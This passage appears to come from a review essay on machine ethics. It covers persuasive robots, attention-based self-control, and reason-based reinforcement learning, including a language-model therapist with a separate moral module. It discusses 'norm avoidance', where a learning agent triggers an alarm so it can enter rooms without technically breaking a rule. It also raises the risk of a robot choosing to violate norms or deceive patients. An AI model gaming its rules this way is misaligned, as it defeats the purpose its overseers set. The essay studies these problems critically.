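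Another defence is that a little manipulation is acceptable if it prevents deaths. A utilitarian might accept this, but the defence would need evidence that the robot changes what people do, which the study did not measure. It would also replace the theory that the robot is supposed to implement.

Persuasion can also work through a person's reasons. CHIBE's *Dr. Lewandowsky talks vaccine messaging* (2026) describes an interview technique for health professionals that the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky presented. The professional first asks about the patient's concerns and affirms the patient's values and beliefs as far as possible, and only then refutes the mistaken beliefs in a way that suits the individual. The professional still wants the patient to accept the vaccine, but the patient's concerns determine what they discuss, so having a goal does not by itself rule out open-mindedness.

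*An Argumentative Dialogue System for COVID-19 Vaccine Information* (Fazzinga, Galassi and Torroni, 2021) describes a system that aims to give correct information rather than persuade. In its example, a user with a latex allergy asks about getting vaccinated. The system has a suitable answer, but it would be wrong for someone who also has bronchial asthma or has had a severe allergic reaction, so the system first asks about both. If the user has asthma, it gives a different answer and, on request, explains that asthma ruled out the first one. The allergy in this example is the user's own, and the system takes into account every relevant fact in the conversation. It has no profile for open-mindedness, but it responds to the user's circumstances more than InfoRob does. However, it was only a proof of concept, without a finished language component or a user study.

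A robot could also try to make its listeners more open-minded. In *Open-mindedness predicts support for public health measures and disbelief in conspiracy theories*, Pärnamets, Alfano and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 46,745 people from 68 countries, collected early in the pandemic. The association does not prove that encouraging open-mindedness would increase support, but it gives designers some reason to doubt that they have to bypass people's reasoning to protect public health. Storytelling does not require bypassing it either. *ACT-R Robots*, from ICAR-CNR, the Italian institute where some of InfoRob's designers work, describes another storytelling robot, which can explain its characters' reasoning to the audience. With these explanations, the robot had a stronger effect on the cognitive part of empathy than a plain narration did.

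Augello and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRob cannot tell when it is ethically acceptable to use its techniques. In the study they assumed it was acceptable and left the question for later work, though they want designers to consider it from the start. The issue extends beyond masks. If someone replaced the robot's sentences with ones against vaccination, the needs would work as before, and the open-minded version would politely suggest an alternative to people who could not avoid the vaccine. As with Olson's axioms, people can at least read InfoRob's sentences in advance. This is much harder with robots that generate their own, the subject of more recent work such as *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026).

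### Whether one rule can be a virtue

Designers could remove the dubious arguments and keep the setting. That would leave roughly one conditional rule: if the user's situation makes the advice impossible to follow, offer an alternative that fits it. The rule is good, but it is doubtful whether an agent that has it is open-minded.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue is a well-entrenched disposition that affects what a person notices, values, feels, chooses and does. It would therefore be reckless to attribute a virtue to someone based on one action, or even a series of similar actions, especially without knowing the person's reasons. InfoRob's alternatives are such a series. Anyone can find the reasons for them by reading the program, but those reasons do not justify attributing a virtue to the robot. The encyclopedia gives the example of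 a person who deals honestly only because honesty is the best policy, and so is not an honest person. If designers switch on open-mindedness because it makes the robot more convincing, as the study suggests it might, the robot's openness has the same defect.

InfoRob's profile is also not entrenched. Augello and colleagues explain, following Aristotle, that people form and strengthen habits by repeating a pattern of actions. Their robot gets its profile at random and keeps it for one conversation. This suited the experiment, and a later version could keep one profile permanently. ACT-R might support something like habit, because base-level activation rises with use, but Augello and colleagues do not describe a robot that became more open-minded with practice.

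A defender could answer that this standard is too high, since even the encyclopedia treats virtue as a matter of degree and calls full virtue rare. *Virtues and vices* (Hurka, 2020) summarises a further challenge from some psychologists, who think that seemingly trivial features of a situation explain more of people's behaviour than we suppose, and that character explains less. If human traits are narrow too, the difference between a person and InfoRob is smaller than it looks.

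This is a fair point about how broad a trait has to be, although philosophers dispute the psychological claim and what follows from it. But a narrow trait still has to be different from a rule. A programmer could give a deontological agent the same conditional as a duty to offer alternatives, and the two robots would say the same things. So InfoRob shows that a designer can implement a norm from virtue ethics. Implementing a virtue would require something closer to practical wisdom, which includes recognising what matters morally in a particular situation. The virtue-theoretic framework for artificial moral cognition in Stenseke's thesis is a more ambitious proposal of this kind.

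A case the designers did not prepare would be a better test than another allergy. For example, a deaf user might tell the robot that she depends on lip-reading and that masks cut her off from other people. An open-minded arguer would see that her problem is other people's masks, not wearing one herself, and might suggest transparent masks or admit that the rule has a drawback it had overlooked. Whatever its setting, InfoRob could offer her an alternative only if someone had already written one for her condition.

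## ARCADIA and self-control

Nothing in InfoRob's program competes with its open-mindedness setting, so it never has to stay open-minded under pressure. But people often know what they ought to do and do something more attractive instead. In *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency*, Bello and Bridewell (2025) built an agent that faces a small version of this problem. According to Hajdas, they chose self-control because they consider it the foundation of every ethical system, including utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics.

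Suppose the hospital robot finds the man on the corridor floor and concludes that it ought to stay with him. Whether it reaches this conclusion by comparing consequences or by applying a duty, the conclusion won't help him if the robot sets off again a few cycles later to meet its noon deadline. A moral theory can guide an agent only if the conclusions the agent draws from it keep influencing what the agent does.

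### One focus of attention per cycle

Bello and Bridewell's agent runs on ARCADIA (Adaptive, Reflective Cognition in an Attention-Driven Integrated Architecture), which they developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture* (Bridewell and Bello, 2015) divides ARCADIA into three parts. Many small programs, called components, do the processing. Their results go into a shared store called accessible content, which includes the contents of working memory. One item from that store is the focus of attention.

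Each cycle works as follows:

1. Every component receives the current focus and the accessible content from the previous cycle. Some components also read a camera or another sensor.
2. Components that find input they can use process it and produce new items, such as an object, an expectation or a request to look somewhere.
3. The new items become the accessible content for the next cycle.
4. An attentional strategy selects one of them as the next focus.

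The attentional strategy is a priority list. In a model that watches for changes in a scene, the list puts changes to objects first, new objects second and requests to look somewhere third. If several items have the same priority, ARCADIA picks one arbitrarily. LIDA also broadcasts one winner per cycle, but its winner is the coalition with the highest activation. ARCADIA ranks items by kind, so a designer can give a weak signal of one kind priority over a strong signal of another.

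ARCADIA binds features such as colour and shape into an object only after it has focused on the region containing them. It can then compare the object with the ones in its visual memory and notice that a colour has changed. It can miss a change in a region it hasn't attended to, and Bridewell and Bello show that it is susceptible to change blindness, the human tendency to overlook even large changes in a scene. Reproducing this tendency is a success for a descriptive model, but the same tendency would be a serious fault in a care robot if it missed a change in the colour of a patient's lips.

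### Thermostats, deer and people

Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, distinguish three degrees of control.

| Degree | Examples | What happens when actions compete | Role of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control₀ | A thermostat, cruise control | A fixed order or a coin flip decides | Implicit in the mechanism |
| Control₁ | A thirsty deer that smells a bear; a Soar agent at an impasse | The agent generates and evaluates possibilities | Mostly still implicit |
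| Control₂ | A person | The agent also considers what it ought to do, and can commit itself to the result | Explicit, so the agent can reason about them |

A utility-maximising program belongs at the bottom of this scale, however good its results are, if the rule "maximise utility" determines its actions. An agent with control₂ represents the same rule as a norm, which it can compare with other norms and sometimes break. Bello and Bridewell's example is a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. Taking it would be stealing because he does not have permission. Buying it would give him permission, but so might an agreement with the shopkeeper. By thinking about the norm in this way, he finds that he could offer to pay later.

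The other requirement is commitment. A woman who has decided to eat healthily walks into the nearest café, notices that she is hungry and buys a doughnut, because nothing else there would satisfy her hunger. She could have gone to another café or, before going in, adopted the explicit goal of not buying a doughnut. To do either, an agent needs to know how its actions will affect what it perceives and how its perceptions will affect what it does.

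Bello and Bridewell place Soar in the middle because it can interrupt its routine at an impasse and simulate the alternatives. They argue that it lacks control₂ because nothing in a Soar substate distinguishes a rote action from one that is open to reflection, and because Soar agents have no awareness of the norms that guide them, even in the thin sense of having the information available. It seems that a programmer could write norms into Soar's working memory like any other fact, but that awareness would come from the program, and Bello and Bridewell want the architecture itself to provide the distinction.

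### The green key and the yellow key

The 2025 experiment takes place in Minigrid, a simple simulated world of square cells. An agent carrying a green key to its base, which counts as morally good, comes across a yellow key that it would be immoral to take. According to Hajdas, a run succeeds if the agent leaves the yellow key alone and continues to the base with the green one. Agents in Minigrid normally carry one object at a time, so taking the yellow key would presumably also mean abandoning the delivery.

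The intention here is to deliver the green key, and the temptation is to pick up the yellow one. With an invented priority list, ARCADIA's cycle could handle them like this:

1. The accessible content includes the intention "take the green key to base".
2. The yellow key comes into view, and a component responds by proposing "pick up the yellow key".
3. Another component detects that the proposal conflicts with the intention and reports the conflict.
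4. The attentional strategy ranks conflicts first, intentions second and proposed actions third. The conflict becomes the focus, and on the next cycle the intention does.
5. The component that moves the agent responds to the focus, and the agent takes another step towards the base.

If a designer swapped the second and third places on the list, the proposal would become the focus after the conflict, and the agent would take the yellow key. In this version, the order of the list resolves the conflict, so the agent's self-control consists of a ranking that somebody wrote for it.

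The real model had a similar limitation at an earlier stage. Hajdas reports that Bello and Bridewell hard-coded the detection of conflicts between actions. Unlike the hungry man, who works out that taking the sandwich would be stealing, the agent did not work out that taking the yellow key was incompatible with its commitment. Its only decision was which key to take, and taking the yellow one was immoral only by stipulation, since it harms nobody in the grid.

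Bello and Bridewell acknowledge that the model falls short of what they had planned to implement. They want to represent desires more robustly and to make attentional priorities influence the focus of attention in meaningful ways. That influence is supposed to produce self-control, so if it was still small, the agent's success is weak evidence that directing attention can overcome a temptation.

### Resisting a temptation and not having one

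Bringing the green key home does not by itself demonstrate self-control. Imagine three robots that all do it:

- a colour-blind robot, whose camera software cannot detect yellow keys;
- an indifferent robot, which detects the key but has no component that proposes taking it;
- a tempted robot, which has such a component but acts on its intention instead.

All three robots would pass the test that Hajdas describes, although only the tempted robot controls itself. Two further runs would distinguish them. In the first, with no green key to deliver and no norm about the yellow one, the tempted robot should pick up the yellow key, while the others still leave it. In the second, the programmers would switch off the part of the tempted robot's attentional strategy that favours intentions, and it should give in. They could also use a log of its accessible content to confirm that the proposal to take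 the yellow key was present during the successful run.

The strength of the temptation matters too. Suppose the yellow key has an attraction of 0.8 and the intention has a strength of 0.6. An agent that always acts on the larger number will take the key. It can resist attractions below 0.6, but then it is only doing what it most wants to do. This is a version of an old puzzle about how people can resist their strongest desire at the moment they have it. Some philosophers think nobody can. Others think attention can change which motive leads to action without first strengthening the better motive. A priority list separate from the strengths would implement that answer, because the intention could win even at 0.6 against 0.8. A sceptic could say that the list is just another measure of what the agent wants most. The further experiments that Bello and Bridewell propose, with better representations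 of desires, would at least make it possible to state this disagreement precisely.

An agent can also control itself by avoiding temptation, as the woman does if she chooses a different café. A robot that planned a route around the yellow key would never have to resist it. This robot would look just like one indifferent to the key in the final run, but its earlier choice of route would distinguish the two.

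The indifferent robot may be the best of the three for the normative design goal. Aristotle ranked the virtuous person, who has no desire to do wrong, above the one who has the desire and overcomes it. A Soar agent with a reject preference for the yellow key would not need willpower, and neither would a DIARC robot whose plan obeys every norm. So the claim that self-control must come before any moral theory is too strong if self-control means resisting temptation. The claim is more plausible if self-control means only that an agent's moral verdicts control its actions.

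However, designers may be unable to build a useful robot that is motivated only by its duty. The hospital robot needs the goals of recharging and delivering linen. Both are good, but either could draw it away from the man on the floor. Such temptations arise from ordinary competition between goals and do not require a desire to do wrong.

### Why a moral agent might need control

In the 2017 article, Bello and Bridewell argue that control is a condition of moral agency itself. Their argument has roughly these steps:

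1. A moral agent can bear responsibility for its actions.
2. An agent is not responsible for what it does if it is unaware of its action and unable to veto it.
3. So a moral agent must be able to consider an action, compare it with its norms and goals, and do something else.
4. This requires norms that the agent can represent and interpret, and the ability to stay committed to its choice despite distractions.
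5. Both abilities require the agent to direct its attention.
6. Therefore a moral agent must be able to control its attention.

The first step sets a higher standard than the usual meaning of "artificial moral agent", which does not imply responsibility. CareBot can fail the standard and still be an artificial moral agent in the usual sense.

The case of Kenneth Parks supports the second step. Parks drove to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal. He could drive and find a knife, so by many definitions in computer science he was acting as an intelligent agent. But he lacked both awareness and the power of veto, so his case doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. Addiction may help separate them. People with an addiction are usually aware of what they are doing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia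 of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* mentions addiction among the disorders in which people lack a kind of control that matters for responsibility.

A critic might object to the fourth step by citing a nurse who catches a falling patient before she has time to think. She deserves credit, though she consulted no explicit norm. Bello and Bridewell accept that implicit norms can guide behaviour, and say they emphasise explicit ones because an agent can give them as reasons. The argument also requires only that an agent be able to reflect on what it did and act differently another time, which the nurse can do and a thermostat cannot.

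The fifth step is the most doubtful. DIARC's planner compares every step of a plan with every norm, without a selective focus of attention. An agent can check everything in a small world, but it needs attention when there is more to consider than it can process, as there would be on a busy ward. The conclusion is therefore convincing for agents with limited resources in rich environments, but the argument does not establish it for every agent.

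*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a simulated failure of control that involves no temptation. A robot has a duty to help injured comrades, but whenever it forms the intention to help one, a virus takes over its actions and makes it assault the person instead. The simulation uses a formal logic in which an agent can represent itself in the first person. An example from the philosopher John Perry illustrates why this matters. Perry followed a trail of sugar through a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, and had a reason to check his own trolley only when he realised that *he* was that shopper.

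Without this self-knowledge, the robot carries out the assault. The program also contradicts itself. The robot intended to help, but the program infers that it intended harm because the robot knows what assault does. In a second version, the robot checks whether each of its actions results from its own intention. It finds none behind the assault and shuts itself down. When there is no virus, the same check lets it treat the injured person.

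The shutdown prevents the assault but leaves the casualty without help, and a virus that also controlled the power switch would defeat it. The check would not protect an agent from the yellow key either. If the agent gave in and decided to take the key, the action would match its intention and pass the check. An agent therefore needs the ability to resist temptation as well as the separate ability to recognise actions that are not its own.

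Another objection is that a designed agent can't control its actions in the sense that matters, because its designers decided what it would do. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä compare designed agents to manipulated humans. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) replies that such agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. If that is right, the fact that someone wrote ARCADIA's priority list does not by itself rule out responsibility.

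Control₂ could also be unwelcome in a robot. Bello and Bridewell consider the ability to do otherwise than instructed part of human-level agency, but this ability also lets an agent decide to violate a norm. A robot may conclude that deceiving a patient is justified, just as the hungry man may conclude that he is justified in stealing the sandwich. A hospital might reasonably prefer a machine with less agency and firmer constraints.

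### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

The argument about Parks appeals to consciousness as well as control. According to the philosopher Neil Levy, whom Bello and colleagues follow, the two are connected because consciousness makes information available throughout the mind, which lets a person compare an action with their reasons and veto it. Bridewell and Bello assume that ARCADIA's accessible content corresponds to the information a person is conscious of. This assumption leaves open whether it feels like anything to be an ARCADIA agent.

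Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious when other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning, can use it. An experience is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to have it. Most of the dispute about machines concerns phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Steve Torrance presents an "organic view", on which only biological organisms can be genuinely sentient, and an artificial agent without sentience is not a proper subject of moral appraisal. If this is correct, no improvement in software could make a system built on LIDA, DIARC or ARCADIA a moral agent in the full sense.

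Wallach and colleagues take the organic view seriously but ask the more practical question of what consciousness contributes to decisions. In LIDA, the global broadcast performs the function of consciousness. They expect machines without feelings to fail at some moral tasks that depend on empathy, but not at every moral task. They call a system functionally moral if it can evaluate whether its available actions are safe and morally acceptable. By this standard, DIARC's planner is functionally moral within its few norms. The agent with the keys barely qualifies because its designers had already evaluated the one choice it faced.

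Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity without phenomenal consciousness could be a moral agent in the demanding sense, able to act for moral reasons and to be responsible. Such an agent needs four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness, but treats access consciousness as clearly necessary.

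Semler argues that acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but that these need not feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without any accompanying feeling. The same goes for wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard or intending to raise an arm. A critic can object that these examples come from conscious people, and that such states might depend on a mind that is conscious at other times. Semler answers that the main theories of belief define it by representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, none of which includes a feeling. The critic then has to explain what those theories leave out.

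Moral concepts are a harder case, because a moral agent presumably needs the concept of pain. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it appropriately, in the sophisticated ways that humans do. A robot that had never felt pain might still know what causes it, recognise it in a silent patient and give it the right weight. Researchers could test whether robots without feelings do this worse than people, as Wallach and colleagues would expect in some cases. But if a robot did it equally well, Torrance would still deny that it was a moral agent, and no further test of its behaviour could settle whether it was one.

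The article's conclusion does not imply that existing systems are moral agents, because the four capacities are demanding. Having a concept plausibly requires the ability to recombine it with others, so that anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". An agent that has the concept of wrongness should therefore be able to consider whether taking the green key might be wrong, for example because it belongs to someone else. The agent in the grid has a hard-coded conflict about the yellow key and no evident way to consider that question. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, submitted at Oxford in January 2025, addresses the wider subject.

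Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also allow for a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. They deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems follow rigid, pre-programmed objectives. On that view, feelings about the yellow key would not be enough to make the agent a moral agent while its designers still fixed its goals.

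## The same goal in reinforcement-learning agents

Designers wrote most of the behaviour of the agents described so far by hand. Other researchers pursue the same normative goal with agents that learn from rewards, usually without a cognitive architecture. If these agents can also have norms that people can inspect and reasons that explain their choices, those advantages do not depend on a cognitive architecture.

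### One reward for everything

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. From many such steps it learns a policy, which picks an action for each state. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In large environments, a neural network usually estimates how much reward each action will lead to in total.

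The obvious way to make a reinforcement-learning agent moral is to reward good conduct as well as success at its task. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes a hypothetical robot that carries packages across a narrow bridge. The robot can knock people off the bridge, and others sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. One plausible reward function gives 1 for a delivery, −1 for pushing someone in, and 1 when everyone is out of the water.

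If we ignore γ, a robot that pushes someone in and then delivers its package gets 0, the same as a robot that never moves. If it also rescues the person, it gets 1, the same as for a harmless delivery. If the designers raise the reward for a rescue to 2, the robot gains by pushing people in and then rescuing them.

Better rewards and penalties can fix these cases, but any choice of values also sets trade-offs that perhaps nobody has considered. Suppose the reward for a rescue is 5, the penalty for a push is 1, and rushing past a person on the bridge has a 50% chance of pushing them in. Rushing then has the higher expected reward whenever waiting would lower the chance of a rescue by more than 10 percentage points. The robot would wait if the drop were 9 points and rush if it were 11, although the designers never decided that this difference matters morally.

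### From facts to duties

Dargasz uses rewards to teach the robot how to do things, and an explicit set of reasons to determine what it ought to do. In this approach, which follows the philosopher John Horty, a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A default rule connects the fact to a duty, which a stronger reason can override. The robot can learn two rules:

- Bridge rule: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them in.
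- Rescue rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

It starts with no rules and no priorities. Three neural networks, trained separately, supply its skills. One delivers packages, one performs rescues, and one predicts which action would push a person off the bridge. At each step, the robot decides as follows:

1. The simulation supplies the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
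2. The facts trigger the rules whose conditions they meet.
3. The robot works out which actions comply with each duty. For a goal, such as a rescue, only the action chosen by the rescue network complies. For a constraint, such as not pushing, every action complies that the third network does not consider too risky.
4. Duties conflict if they have no action in common. The robot then follows the rule with the higher priority, or picks one at random if they have no ranking.
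5. If a goal is among the remaining duties, the rescue network takes control. If there are only constraints, the delivery network stays in control, but a filter called a shield removes the unsafe actions and the robot takes the best of the others.

The shield is a hard constraint like those in DIARC's planner, but it covers one action at a time, and a conflict does not leave the robot without a plan.

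When the robot acts wrongly, a "moral judge" gives it the duty it should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for that duty. The robot adds this as a rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had just followed. People could act as the judge, but in the experiments it was a program with fixed rules, so the results do not show how well people would teach the robot.

In the published algorithm, corrections add rankings but never delete them. If the judge reversed its decision about which rule has priority, each rule would outrank the other. Under Horty's definitions, the two rules would defeat each other, and when they conflicted the robot would recognise neither duty.

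### One person on the bridge, another in the water

In the main test scenario, the robot is heading south directly behind a person on the bridge while someone else is in the water near the southern shore. The duties conflict because the bridge rule allows every action except a step south, and the rescue network chooses a step south.

Without a ranking, the robot might pick the bridge rule and step aside. The judge would reply that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was in the water. The robot would then rank the rescue rule higher, and next time it would step south and push the person off the bridge.

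After 100 episodes of feedback, Dargasz tested the robot in 1,000 more. It delivered the package in every episode and completed a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone entered the water. It pushed someone into the water 44 times, exactly the number of episodes with a conflict. This is good evidence that the robot followed the ranking it had learned.

However, the pushes were apparently unnecessary, because the robot could have waited one step and still saved the other person. A comparison agent learned to do this, using a single policy trained on a weighted sum of delivery and moral rewards. The moral rewards had enough weight to guarantee that the best policy put them first. This agent also made all 1,000 deliveries, pushed nobody, and completed a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. It encountered more accidents than the reason-based robot because it had learned where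 people would fall and waited there, while the reason-based robot often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

Dargasz replies that the comparison agent had overfitted to the simulation, since a real robot would not know how long a person can stay afloat. This is a fair criticism of the comparison agent, but it is a weaker defence of the pushing, because someone who does not know how long a swimmer will last can still consider the odds.

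Another experiment made the outcomes random. A person in the water had a 10% risk of drowning at each step, and a collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing the other person in. In 1,000 runs that began with the conflict, the robot pushed 456 people in and arrived in time for 761 rescues. Waiting one step would have reduced the rescues by about a tenth, to roughly 685, but it would have prevented most of the pushes if the person on the bridge had then moved on. With a 30% risk of drowning, the robot pushed 450 people in and arrived in time for only 413 rescues.

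The robot behaved the same way in both cases because its rules contain no probabilities. Dargasz counts this as moral robustness, since a trivial change in the odds cannot reverse the robot's priorities, but accepts that it is also a limitation. Part of the conflict comes from how the robot interprets the duty to rescue. It complies only if it takes the step its rescue network ranks highest, so even a harmless delay counts as a violation. A duty to arrive in time would often have let the robot keep both people safe.

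### Correct rules and wrong actions

Dargasz also changed the simulation after training. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes.

| Change after training | Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with a rescue | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who blocked the left bridge now blocks the right one | Reason-based | 1,000 | Not applicable | 438 |
| The same | Weighted rewards | 477 | Not applicable | 195 |
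| People fall in at a different place | Reason-based | 1,000 | 99 of 396 | 0 |
| The same | Weighted rewards | 1,000 | 61 of 791 | 7 |

The 438 pushes are the most worrying result because inspecting only the robot's rules would not have revealed the problem. The robot detected no conflict between duties, and its bridge rule was as good as before. But its third network had learned to predict a person only on the left bridge, so the shield let the robot walk into the person on the right.

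The duty a network learns can also differ from the one the judge meant. The judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network learned only to avoid knocking people off, because the designer's penalty covered nothing else. Some moral content therefore still depends on a reward function, even though the robot's list of reasons looks complete.

The modular design did make repairs easier. It needed only a new rescue network when people fell in at a different place, and two new networks when the blocked bridge changed. The comparison agent needed a new weight and complete retraining each time. On a larger grid with three bridges and four moving people, calculating that weight took longer than a two-hour limit, while the reason-based robot completed rescues in 568 of 577 episodes.

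### What a reward can represent

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask which moral concepts apply to the parts of a reinforcement-learning agent. Metanormative theory is the philosophical study of what morality, self-interest and other sources of "oughts" have in common. A separate moral reward function can supply a moral standard, so that an action counts as right if it belongs to the policy with the most moral reward. But a single number allows for only one kind of moral reason. A promise to a friend and a danger to a child's life seem to be different kinds, and they probably cannot always be added together.

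Designers lose the standard altogether if they mix moral penalties with rewards for the task. Knoks and Slavkovik find this problem in a Pac-Man program that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The reward function it learned penalised eating ghosts but also rewarded clearing the board, so it represented neither morality nor success in the game.

Their example of moral uncertainty is "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd test by Abel and colleagues. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The agent can also ask a companion, who knows the answer. If both possibilities are equally likely and the wrong act earns nothing, the expected rewards are

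- 0.5 for baking immediately;
- 1.5 for killing immediately;
- 2 for asking first (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3).

The agent asks its companion, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik object that by the agent's own standard, killing is the right act in one of the two cases. The design assumes that a true moral reward function exists and that the companion can reveal it, which leaves out most of what makes moral uncertainty difficult. Without a companion, the agent would kill simply because the rewards are larger under the view that favours killing.

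Dargasz's robot does better by one of Knoks and Slavkovik's criteria, that an agent should be able to explain its overall verdict by the reasons that contributed to it. The robot can report that it went south because someone was in the water, but it cannot explain why this is a reason, since that would require a moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise a different reinforcement-learning method for ranking its values in the same order in every situation. A danger to someone's life outweighs a dinner appointment, but a small benefit to the same person might not. The objection also applies to Dargasz's robot, which uses fixed priorities even though Horty's framework allows them to depend on the situation.

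### Exceptions that an agent can create

Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives more attention to context. The learning agent corresponds to Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a normative supervisor corresponds to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. Advisors representing stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, one argument might be that a medical emergency suspends a speed limit, and a counterargument that ice on the road reinstates it. The agent learns from the verdicts as well as from its task. Another algorithm extracts such arguments automatically, so designers do not have to write them all.

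Alcaraz also identifies a danger called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to obey its norms while defeating their purpose. Suppose the hospital's linen robot may enter a patient's room only when an alarm sounds inside. If it learns to set off the alarm whenever it has sheets to deliver, it never breaks the norm. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce this behaviour in learning agents, but DIARC's planner could produce it too if it had an action for triggering the alarm, because the resulting plan would satisfy every constraint.

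### A language model with a separate moral module

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) extends the reason-based design to other agents, including language models. A moral module uses rules and priorities to determine which types of action are permissible. The language model must then choose a specific action of a permitted type, and a guard blocks any other action.

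Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes.

1. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module tells the language model to protect it, and the therapist does nothing.
2. A human advisor objects that it should have reported the danger. The module adds a duty to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.
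3. The patient sends the message again and asks the therapist not to intervene. The new duty conflicts with his wish, and the module has no ranking for these two rules. It therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and the language model decides.

The last step returns the hardest moral decision to the component whose reasoning is least transparent. Another correction could add the missing ranking, but only after the therapist had chosen wrongly or someone had anticipated the case. The guard can easily check whether a telephone number belongs to an emergency service, but checking whether a sentence indirectly reveals a patient's identity is much harder.

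Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept programs for reinforcement learning and language models, but they have not yet measured the full system's reliability or how much its moral constraints reduce performance. The therapist example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it works.

### What an architecture could still add

Dargasz's robot has several of the advantages that proponents claim for cognitive architectures. People can read its norms and see which reason determined its duty, and engineers can replace one skill without rebuilding the rest. These benefits come from separating norms from skills, which does not require a general theory of memory, attention and decision-making. Hajdas's review excluded systems with neural networks, so it could not answer whether explicit reasoning makes their faults easier to trace. The 438 pushes suggest that it does so only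 in the part of the system that does the reasoning.

The robot lacks much of what an architecture is supposed to provide. The simulation signals that someone is in the water, so the robot never has to pick out a silent patient from everything else around it, as LIDA's attention mechanisms are designed to do. It has no memory of earlier episodes. It also can't compare the results of rushing and waiting before it chooses between duties, whereas a Soar agent with the necessary knowledge could do so in a substate. However, CareBot's designers had only planned such comparisons, not implemented them.

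The case for closer integration is stronger. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds moral considerations into an agent's planning and execution loop instead of into a standalone module, because moral decisions have to interact with a task as it unfolds. One of Dargasz's experiments supports this. A delivery network trained without the shield kept trying to cross a blocked bridge, and the robot delivered none of its 1,000 packages. When the network trained with the shield in place, it learned to use the other bridge, and the robot delivered them all.

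## How the systems compare

Dargasz could compare the reason-based robot with a rival because both carried packages across the same simulated bridges. Nobody has tested two of the agents built on cognitive architectures on the same task, so we can compare only their designs and whatever tests their builders ran. The table covers the seven that are meant to act well. Almost none of them have worked outside a laboratory, so the column on change lists what could change without a programmer editing the agent's moral content.

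| System | Source of norms | Representation | Rule for choosing | What can change after deployment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA: CareBot | Designers | Detectors, activations and schemes, with no explicit norms | The most active coalition wins the broadcast, then the best-matching scheme | Nothing reported, though LIDA's design includes learning | A worked example in a simulation |
| DIARC: norm-aware planner | Human operators | Conditions on every step of a plan | Any plan that reaches the goal and meets every condition, otherwise none | Place, goal and available actions; the interface would accept new norms | One command in four places, with recorded sensor data |
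| Companion: norm learning | Speakers, plus designers' axioms | Frames for norms, with evidence for each evaluation | Axioms override testimony; SocialBot acts only if it can prove permission | Learned norms, but not axioms | 109 reversed norms; 1,536 artificial dialogues |
| Soar: home robot | Designers | If–then rules with scores or a set order | The highest score, or the set order | The user's health data | Whether the robot followed its own ranking or laws |
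| Cogent: drone agents | Whoever writes the network | Weighted links between propositions | The most coherent combination | Nothing reported | Engineers watched the network during simulated strikes |
| ACT-R: InfoRob | Designers | Needs, prepared sentences and a setting for open-mindedness | A sentence that meets the current need; persuasive technique at random | Estimates of the user's knowledge and willingness | A questionnaire for 63 people |
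| ARCADIA: key-carrying agent | Designers | An intention and a hard-coded conflict | Whatever the attentional strategy selects as the focus | Nothing reported | Whether the agent brought the green key home |

The Soar row combines two versions of a robot from the same group. The 2017 version compares scores. The later version, described in *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018), uses modified versions of Asimov's laws to set the order in which it selects a food or recommends an alternative that suits the user's health. The priorities of its rules for meals and emergencies depend on the family's circumstances.

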